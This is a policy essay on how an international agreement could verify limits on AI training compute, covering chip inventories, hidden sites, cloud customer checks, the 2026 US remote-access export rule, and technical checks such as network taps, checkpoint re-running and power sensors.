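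Making 300 checks works about as well at a site with a million chips as at one with 10,000. But at the larger site, a missing 1% is 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a gap, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that the inspectors notice every missing chip. They may not notice if the owner has put a replica in its place, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. If the owner replaced every missing chip with a replica and half the replicas fooled the inspectors, the chance of detection with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

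Inspectors who check whole servers can also overestimate how many independent checks they have made. If the owner removed entire servers, opening 38 servers with eight chips each counts as 38 independent checks, not 304, and the chance of finding a 1% gap is 32%.

Sampling chips from the owner's declaration can't reveal chips that the owner never declared. To find those, inspectors have to pick racks at random on the site and check whether their chips appear in the declaration.

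Repeat visits raise the chance of detection if the chips stay missing. Four visits with a 26% chance each give a combined chance of about 70%. An owner who brought the chips back before every visit would escape detection, so the inspectors also need the cameras and the short notice. A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair, so the draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip and counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

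Governments may still resist inspections because some large data centres run their classified networks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to non-AI work, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would mostly enter buildings unrelated to the agreement. The draft therefore calls for states to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can.

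### Looking for undeclared sites

A state that wanted to break the agreement would probably do so at an undeclared site rather than one monitored by foreign cameras. Others would first have to find the site, and the evidence they could use would depend heavily on its size.

Chip totals can show that some chips are missing, but not where they are. Power data can narrow the search for a large site. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible from space. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could spot the digging. A state might instead disguise the data centre as a factory that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter. Economists have similarly used electricity data to check whether China was exaggerating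 its economic growth.

Small sites are much harder to find this way. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, which makes a site with any given computing capacity easier to hide. If that continued, the same capacity would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years. The largest sites, meanwhile, are becoming harder to miss. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

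Finding a site through sales records or insiders depends much less on its size. Even a small secret site needs chips that someone sold, and it has technicians and researchers who might talk.

The table combines Scher and colleagues' ratings of what would be very useful to foreign observers with the time each site would need at 40% of peak. The power figures assume about 1 kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Most useful evidence |
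|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Satellites, power data, sales records, whistleblowers |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days | The same |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Sales records and whistleblowers, sometimes satellites |
| **100** | 100 kW | 290 days | 79 years | Sales records and whistleblowers |
| **16** | 16 kW | 5 years | 500 years | Sales records and whistleblowers |

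These ratings are expert judgements that the researchers did not test. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team looks for ways to evade the checks, and these exercises would provide better evidence.

Published estimates of how large a hidden site could be differ somewhat. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide sites with 5,000 chips each, and that searching for data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. A year later, Scher and colleagues were more optimistic about the search and thought intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They were unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expected the search to become quite difficult below 100.

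We can calculate how long a hidden site would need to reach a compute threshold more easily than we can estimate how long it could stay hidden. With 5,000 chips, a developer could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six days but would need about 19 months to reach 10^26, so a lower threshold gives investigators far less time to find the site. Even 19 months may be too short, since Iraq's secret uranium enrichment and the illegal production of CFC-11 both went undetected for longer.

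If investigators found a site, the government that controls the territory could cut off its electricity. A foreign government would usually have to ask to visit first, which would give the owner time to move the chips.

### The limit of 16 chips

Any agreement that relies on inspections needs a minimum size for the sites it covers. The draft by the MIRI researchers sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, and any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything.

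The limit is supposed to make a prohibited run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years, assuming that the chips run at 50% of peak and use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed.

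One objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest known training runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s roughly 2,500 years. Those runs did not cause a catastrophe, so an agreement could arguably allow unmonitored clusters of 64. Even if better algorithms cut the required computation to a tenth, 64 H100s would still take about 60 years to match the 2025 models. A higher limit would also spare inspectors from looking for thousands of clusters, each small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

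The main reply is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third each year, which would leave it at 1/729 of its starting level after six years. A cluster of 64 H100s could then train a model that matches the largest of 2025 in about ten months, if it had enough memory, and a cluster of 16 could do so in under three and a half years.

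The estimate is an average of past progress, and future progress might be slower or faster. The draft would also ban much of the research behind that progress. If the ban worked, a limit of 64 chips might be safe for a long time. If it failed, even the limit of 16 would eventually be too high, and Scher and colleagues already mention lowering it to 8.

Finding such small clusters may be a bigger problem than choosing the number. A foreign government could not detect 16 chips from space or from their electricity use. It would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and the host country's police. That could work against companies and private individuals, but it would work much less well if the host government owned the chips.

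### Training across many sites

A developer could evade limits on individual sites by dividing a large training run among several sites, each below the limit. MIRI points out that monitoring only the largest data centres would give cheats a reason to do this.

How practical it is to find and inspect data centres depends on what kind of sites they are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between one organisation that coordinates training across its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and many contributors who pool their computers, as in the INTELLECT-1 project.

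Companies already train models across several large data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini models. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Such projects also leave traces. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with optical fibre.

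Pooling thousands of small sites over the internet is harder, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* shows. An honest company has little reason to accept the difficulty, but a state that wanted to avoid inspectors might accept it. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that large runs over many separate sites would become feasible, with an efficiency loss that a determined state could tolerate. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that training spread over small sites weakens the 16-chip limit and proposed tighter registration rules.

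One answer is to apply limits to the owner or the training run as well as to the building. The draft already treats chips as a single cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. At declared sites, inspectors could add up everything one company owns and ask to see how its sites are connected. They would still need a way to tell whether those sites had worked on the same model.

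Splitting chips among more undeclared sites makes each site harder to find but gives investigators more sites to look for. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips at 20 sites, and each site has a 10% chance of being found in a given year (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, the chance that investigators find at least one site that year is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In reality the chances would not be independent. The sites might share suppliers and staff, so finding one could expose the rest, but a state that was good at hiding one site would probably be good at hiding all of them.

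Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because the number of chips stays the same however the owner divides them among buildings. This works best for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory. To find chips that disappeared before the agreement began, investigators would still have to find the building or someone willing to tell them where it is.

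## Cloud providers and remote access

A company that rents from a cloud provider can train a model on chips it has never owned or seen. An inspector may confirm a register's record that a chip is in Malaysia while the person using it is in Beijing. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this worked under American export controls. By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

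Checking where the chips are does not help when customers use them remotely, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The cloud provider can do more, since it needs some information about its customers to bill them and can cut off their access. An agreement could therefore require providers to identify their large customers and report how much computing each one rents.

### What a provider knows

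| | What a provider normally knows | What it normally doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Name, address and contact details | Who ultimately controls the customer, or whom the customer is working for |
| **Payment** | The amount and the account that pays | Where the money came from |
| **Chips** | Type, number and location | What the customer rents from other providers |
| **Time** | When the rental starts and ends, and how busy the chips are | Whether the chips did one long run or many small jobs |
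| **Network** | The amount of traffic and the internet addresses at each end | What the traffic contains |
| **Work** | Any software that the provider supplies | The model, the data and the purpose |

Many providers could find out more about their customers' activity, because they control the machines. But their contracts usually promise customers confidentiality, and customers can encrypt their data. A provider that runs the training software for a customer sees much more than one that only rents out the machines.

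Billing records alone can rule out a large training run. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the customer cannot have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP on those machines. A satellite analyst has to estimate the number of chips and how long they worked on one job, but the provider's invoices list both figures.

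Like a chip count, a cloud invoice for 50,000 chips would show only that a large training run was possible. Distinguishing such a run from other work would require technical checks on the workload.

### Early attempts at customer checks

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud providers, so that the government could find out whether foreigners were training AI models in American data centres (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). A KYC check establishes who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

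In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records such as their payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

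The proposal would have done little about foreign companies that bought American chips and rented them out abroad. BIS, the American export-control agency, could influence those companies through their chip supply. In October 2024 it created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

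The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, with an exemption for small purchases. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the scheme for approved data centres.

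It remained unclear whether renting counted as an export. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed most of this gap with its rule of 19 November 2026, which also tightened the checks on foundries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

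Under the rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The headquarters test means that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. It comes from the older controls on chip sales, which BIS (2026) had restated in guidance that May.

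A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. An H100 performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which differs only by rounding. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

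At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. A customer just below the threshold therefore couldn't train a model on the scale of the largest ones, but could still train one that the strictest draft treaty would ban.

The rule covers several obvious ways around the threshold:

- **Several sites.** The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources and balance work over a network as a single whole.
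- **Hidden owners.** Sellers have to find out whether persons in the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly.
- **Middlemen.** A licence is also necessary if a customer from elsewhere uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a Japanese software firm rented 1,000 H100s in Thailand for this purpose, the seller would need to know about the firm's client as well as the firm.
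- **Later changes.** A data centre might buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. Its owner or operator would then need a licence, even if someone else had originally imported the chips.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

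Sellers depend on data centres for most of this information, so they have to ask how a data centre checks its customers, and the data centre may refuse to answer. Under Holland & Knight's reading of the rule, a refusal creates a presumption that the seller knows of a prohibited use, so the seller would need a licence. The National Law Review describes a refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead. The second reading leaves more room for other evidence, but under either one, a data centre that refuses to answer will find it harder to buy chips. This would help an international agreement, because inspectors would not have to prove what a silent provider was hiding.

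The rule does not require a licence for computing power that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. Companies must file an online report to use the exemption. The exemption is hard to enforce because it depends on the customer's purpose, which providers normally can't see, and the same chips can train a language model. To check a claim, BIS would need evidence about the computing work itself.

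The rule may also face challenges in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered chips bought for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

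If BIS is right about 2023, many data centres may have broken the law without realising it, which gives them a reason to say little about their past customers. The parties to an agreement could avoid this problem by regulating rentals from a fixed date and not punishing data centres for earlier contracts.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore that American officials linked to smuggling, is a cloud company. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that authorities have investigated for more than two years whether it diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In late November 2026, the United States put the company and its subsidiaries in Thailand and Malaysia on a trade blacklist, which essentially blocks further chip shipments to them. The blacklisting was an administrative decision and does not prove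 that Megaspeed diverted chips.

Two years is long compared with a training run, since a developer with 29,000 H100s could complete seven runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time, one after another. The blacklisting also does nothing about chips that Megaspeed already has. Nvidia acted 17 months before the government did, which suggests that a supplier can respond faster than a regulator, perhaps because it needs less proof to refuse a sale.

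The case is weaker evidence of how long it takes to detect a breach. Authorities suspected Megaspeed from the start of the investigation, and they may have gathered strong evidence long before they acted. They may also have had trouble telling a breach from lawful business. Moving the chips to China would have been illegal, while renting them to Chinese companies from Singapore or Malaysia appeared to be legal until November 2026. Pings could have shown whether the chips had moved, but not who was using them.

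If Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had joined an agreement, their inspectors could have visited the data centres, counted the chips and asked for the customer records. This might have settled the main question in weeks, but it would have depended on all three governments cooperating, and two of them had fast-growing data-centre industries to protect.

### How a developer could avoid the checks

A developer can split its work among several providers. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so a developer that stayed just below 12 million TPP at each provider would need 39 providers. If it connected the machines itself, the sites might count as linked data centres, but no provider would know about the others. Training across so many sites would be difficult and inefficient.

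Splitting the work among providers would make the payments much less conspicuous. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the whole run would cost about $140 million, and a provider should notice an unknown company trying to spend that much. With 39 providers, each would receive about $3.6 million.

The developer would probably also use shell companies, because 39 accounts in one name would be easy to connect. Banks have struggled with shell companies for decades, and nothing suggests that cloud providers would be better at finding the real owners. Cloud providers also have the same conflict of interest as banks, though a long training run gives them more time to notice something suspicious.

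Providers outside the regime are another problem. The American rule reaches foreign data centres because they need American chips. An operator that uses only Chinese chips has much less reason to care about American licences, and strict rules for other providers could drive customers to it. American pressure may still lead other governments to act. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

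Developers that own their data centres, as SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, don't need a cloud provider. Google both develops models and rents out chips, so it would have to report on itself. Even when the developer and the provider are separate companies, they may not be independent. Anthropic uses Amazon's campus in Indiana, and Amazon is one of its largest investors. An agreement that relied only on customer checks would therefore miss some of the most important training runs. To cover them, it would need to put the same duties on anyone who operates a large number of chips.

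### Customer privacy

Customers have good reasons to object to reporting. A record of how many chips a developer rents, and for how long, can reveal when its next model is due. A government might also use such records to watch companies for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Bernabei and colleagues raise these concerns mainly about monitoring built into chips. They ask who would do the checking, how the information would stay secure and whether collecting it would violate privacy. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI break into the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. The FBI paid someone else to do it, so no court decided whether the government could have forced Apple to help. To limit the intrusion, Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting only a few facts, such as whether a run exceeds a compute threshold, and none of the training data.

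Customer checks by cloud providers are less intrusive than that, because providers already collect most of the information, though passing it on would be new. A reporting threshold also protects most customers, since few businesses rent hundreds of advanced chips at once. A higher threshold protects privacy better but makes it easier for developers to avoid detection by splitting their work. Lowering the threshold to 100 H100s would mean the developer in the example needed 290 accounts instead of 39, but it would also add many more ordinary companies to the records.

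### What an international version would need

The American rule is meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, so China could hardly sign a treaty based on it. An agreement that included China would have to cover every large customer, wherever it was based. Ownership checks would then be used to add up everything one owner rents.

The parties would first need common thresholds. The American threshold is based on how much computing power a customer can use at one time, whereas most draft treaties limit the total used in a training run. A customer with 760 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over a year without exceeding 12 million TPP. Providers would therefore have to report how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

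They would also need to combine their customer records, or nobody would notice a run split among 39 providers. This could work as follows:

1. A provider identifies any customer that rents more than a set number of chips, including the customer's ultimate owner.
2. It reports the owner, the type and number of chips, and the dates to its national regulator.
3. The regulator replaces the owner's name with a code that is the same in every country and sends the record to a joint body.
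4. The joint body adds up the records for each code. If the total is large enough for a prohibited or undeclared run, it asks the regulators involved to investigate.

This would keep most customers' names inside their own countries. Its success would depend on providers correctly identifying the same owner each time, which shell companies are meant to prevent.

Regulators would have to supervise the providers too. They could pose as customers with suspicious ownership and see which providers accepted them, as researchers have done with firms that set up shell companies. They could also check a provider's accounts against the chip register:

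chip-hours available = chip-hours rented + chip-hours for own use + idle chip-hours

Regulators could check a cloud provider's usage reports against its electricity use. A provider with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports renting out 4 million and using 1 million itself, the other 2.2 million should be idle. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so a power bill too large for the reported use would suggest that the provider had left a customer out.

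The agreement would also have to specify who counts as the provider. Mondaq notes that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the computers and control access to them. The duty to identify customers would fit best with whoever sells the computing time. If that company resold capacity it had rented from another, both companies would need to keep records.

The agreement would have to include the United States, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are based, and China, where Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are based, because these are the largest providers. Each government can regulate its own companies' foreign branches to some extent, but only the host country can send inspectors into a building without anyone else's permission. Japan, South Korea and the larger European countries would therefore need to join too. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would also matter,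 since BIS considers them likely routes for diverted chips, as would the United Arab Emirates, for which the new rule requires licences unless BIS has approved the companies involved.

China has some familiarity with customer checks because BIS required Chinese H200 buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Because so many of those chips have been held up in Hong Kong, there is little evidence of how well Chinese companies would do this.

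Other countries may see the checks as a way to keep them behind. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which argued that Biden's order would reinforce "American dominance" by slowing AI development abroad. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar reluctance from South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are all building AI industries. Members could offer these countries easier access to chips in return for supervising their providers, much as the 2024 scheme for approved data centres tied faster deliveries to assurances from the host country.

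A treaty among all these states could take years. Bernabei and colleagues note that 11 years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and a working IAEA statute. Customer checks could start sooner, because the United States and China could each impose them on their own providers by domestic law and agree later on how to combine the records.

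## Checking what a training run was

Inspectors cannot tell a training run from inference (running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions) using chip counts, power bills and cloud invoices. They need evidence about the computation itself.

Suppose a developer declares that its 10,000 H100s spent 100 days on inference and on one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check that the run used the code, data and amount of computation the developer reported, and that the chips did no undeclared work. Safety tests also depend on an accurate declaration, since a test is worthless if the developer hands over a different model from the one it trained.

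Besides giving notice of a run, a declaration of this kind would include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, the code and some intermediate results. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose having computers examine them where no inspector could read or copy them.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical, and they thought a violator could probably get around all three until researchers had made substantial progress.

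| | What inspectors start from | What they get | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chip** | The chip's own record of its work | A signed certificate for each job | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| **Network taps** | Samples of the data that passes between machines | Signs that the traffic does or doesn't fit the declared job | The taps, and the absence of any other route for data |
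| **Power sensors and re-running** | Power readings, plus the declared code, data and saved models | The amount of computing time that nobody has explained | The sensors, and the computers that repeat the work |

### Security features in the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. Under an agreement, the approved software could keep a record for inspectors. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work:

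1. The operator loads a job, labels it as training or inference, and specifies where in the chip's memory the model and data are.
2. The system software checks these labels against what the code does.
3. The software creates a certificate that links the finished model to the code and data behind it, and signs it with a secret key inside the chip.
4. The chip keeps a count of its certificates, so that the operator cannot quietly delete one.

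Inspectors could then examine the model itself through Confidential Computing, a feature that encrypts data and lets only one agreed program read it. Both sides can read the program in advance, and the developer can check that it releases only, for example, a pass or a fail. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

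This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, because at the others inspectors have to infer it from outside. However, the chip under inspection also produces the evidence, so, as with location pings, the United States would have to trust Huawei's hardware and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Such features also have a poor general record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

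According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's Confidential Computing is suitable for limited checks on a single chip, but not yet for a whole frontier training run, which connects tens of thousands of chips.

### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, because each does only part of the work. A network tap copies some of this traffic. Inspectors would take random samples, including the instructions the chips receive, and re-run some of those instructions on computers that both sides had secured. They would then compare the samples with the code the developer declared, a step that Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

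Taps on the connections between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections are proprietary and very fast, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss whatever happens inside each server. A tap between servers that recorded 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so inspectors could not simply keep everything.

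Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps only where the data centre connects to the outside world. A device would calculate hashes of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes, leaving the data with the operator. Later, inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

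The design also addresses the operator's distrust of the inspectors. A glass splitter on the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. Neither side has to rely on a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

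The taps would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but only if guards and cameras kept anyone from carrying it out on a disk. They would not stop the secret training run itself.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network to prevent large runs as well as detect them. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough for text answers but too slow for the exchanges between groups that a large training run needs.

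A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, and every group must send out two bytes per weight after each update, or 140 gigabytes. If the outside connection carries 20 megabytes a second, one exchange takes almost two hours, and a run with 10,000 updates would spend more than two years on exchanges. A typical chatbot's traffic takes about 200 bytes for each small piece of text, so the same connection could carry about 100,000 pieces a second.

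Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It would become less effective as researchers found ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges, and a group of chips could still train a small model by itself.

### Re-running the work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Inspectors can use these to test a declaration without repeating the whole run. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one onto a secure computer, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one. They can also test inference by rerunning a sample of past queries on the declared model and comparing the answers with the originals.

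Re-run results may not match the originals exactly, because small differences in how chips round numbers add up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system, designed for customers of AI companies, that re-runs blocks of work in a secure part of a computer and accepts differences within a set tolerance. Inspectors would need a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences but too narrow to let a false record pass.

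A harder problem is that a developer might construct a record that passes the test without doing the declared training. Baker and colleagues propose making this more difficult by requiring developers to randomise the model's starting numbers and the order of its training data in a way that inspectors can confirm. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. Developers also cannot randomise the data order when a model learns from material it generates during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. Developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, so this gap affects an important part of their work.

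### What power sensors can detect

Re-running shows whether declared work is genuine, and power sensors help show whether the chips also did something else. Inspectors can't read the number of operations directly from a power meter, because an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software quality. They can instead look at the pattern of power use over time, which differs between training and inference.

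*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from the current a GPU draws. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only from recordings of permitted activity (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

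Other researchers had trained their software on labelled examples of both training and inference. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with this method and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%, but that detection fell for some disguises absent from those examples, in one case to 43%. Training the software only on permitted work means its developers don't have to guess every disguise in advance.

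The recordings of permitted work then become the weak point. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made it useless, though the fault was obvious. When Kimpson secretly included some training, the system could miss later training without raising an alarm. Testing the system on known training exposed only some of these failures. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip does while they make the recordings.

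These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about a thousandth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and nobody playing the operator adjusted the disguises to defeat this detector. At a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor and the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A real training run would set off many sensors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but someone would have to show that this works with thousands of chips.

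Larger trials have begun. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo is the hardware engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's test. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no results from either project.

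### A small compute account

Inspectors can combine these checks in what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They take the total computation the chips could have done, subtract the declared computation they have confirmed, and see how much is left.

In the example, 10,000 H100s provide 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. At 40% of its peak speed, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the declared training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP should have taken 13.9 million chip-hours. The figures for inference and idle time are invented.

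| | Chip-hours | How inspectors confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity of the site** | 24.0 million | Chip inventory |
| **Declared training run** | −13.9 million | Re-running between checkpoints |
| **Declared inference** | −6.0 million | Re-running sample questions |
| **Idle time** | −2.4 million | Low power readings |
| **Unexplained** | 1.7 million | |

The unexplained 1.7 million chip-hours are 7% of the total. At the same speed, the chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. That is too little for an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, but enough for one of 10^24 FLOP, which the strictest draft treaty would ban.

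The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the developer had actually achieved 50% of peak, its declared run would have taken only 11.1 million chip-hours. The unexplained time would rise to 4.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 8 × 10^24 operations. A modest, undisclosed improvement in efficiency would more than triple the amount of computation the developer could hide.

Baker and colleagues would guard against this by assuming that declared work ran efficiently and counting only the time an efficient operator would have needed. This would be unfair to an honest developer with mediocre software, which would appear to be hiding 2.8 million chip-hours that it had wasted. They suggest that inspectors could help such a developer become more efficient, or use the pattern of power use as further evidence. Sites that also run weather or physics simulations would need another line in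 the account for that work, and a separate way to check it.

A remainder of 7% is also much more computation at a larger site. At Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 7% of 100 days' capacity would be enough for about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. An agreement should therefore limit the amount of unexplained computation rather than the percentage, so the largest sites would need the most precise accounts.

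### The case for compute thresholds

Even a perfect account of a training run gives only the number of operations it used. The meaning of that number for safety depends on the compute threshold, and lawmakers have chosen several. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's and New York's laws on frontier models apply above 10^26 FLOP, though New York's only takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws bans training above its threshold.

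MIRI notes that the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most computation. Counting computation also has practical advantages over testing the model. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and two governments are more likely to agree on a number of operations than on how dangerous a model is.

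### How thresholds become outdated

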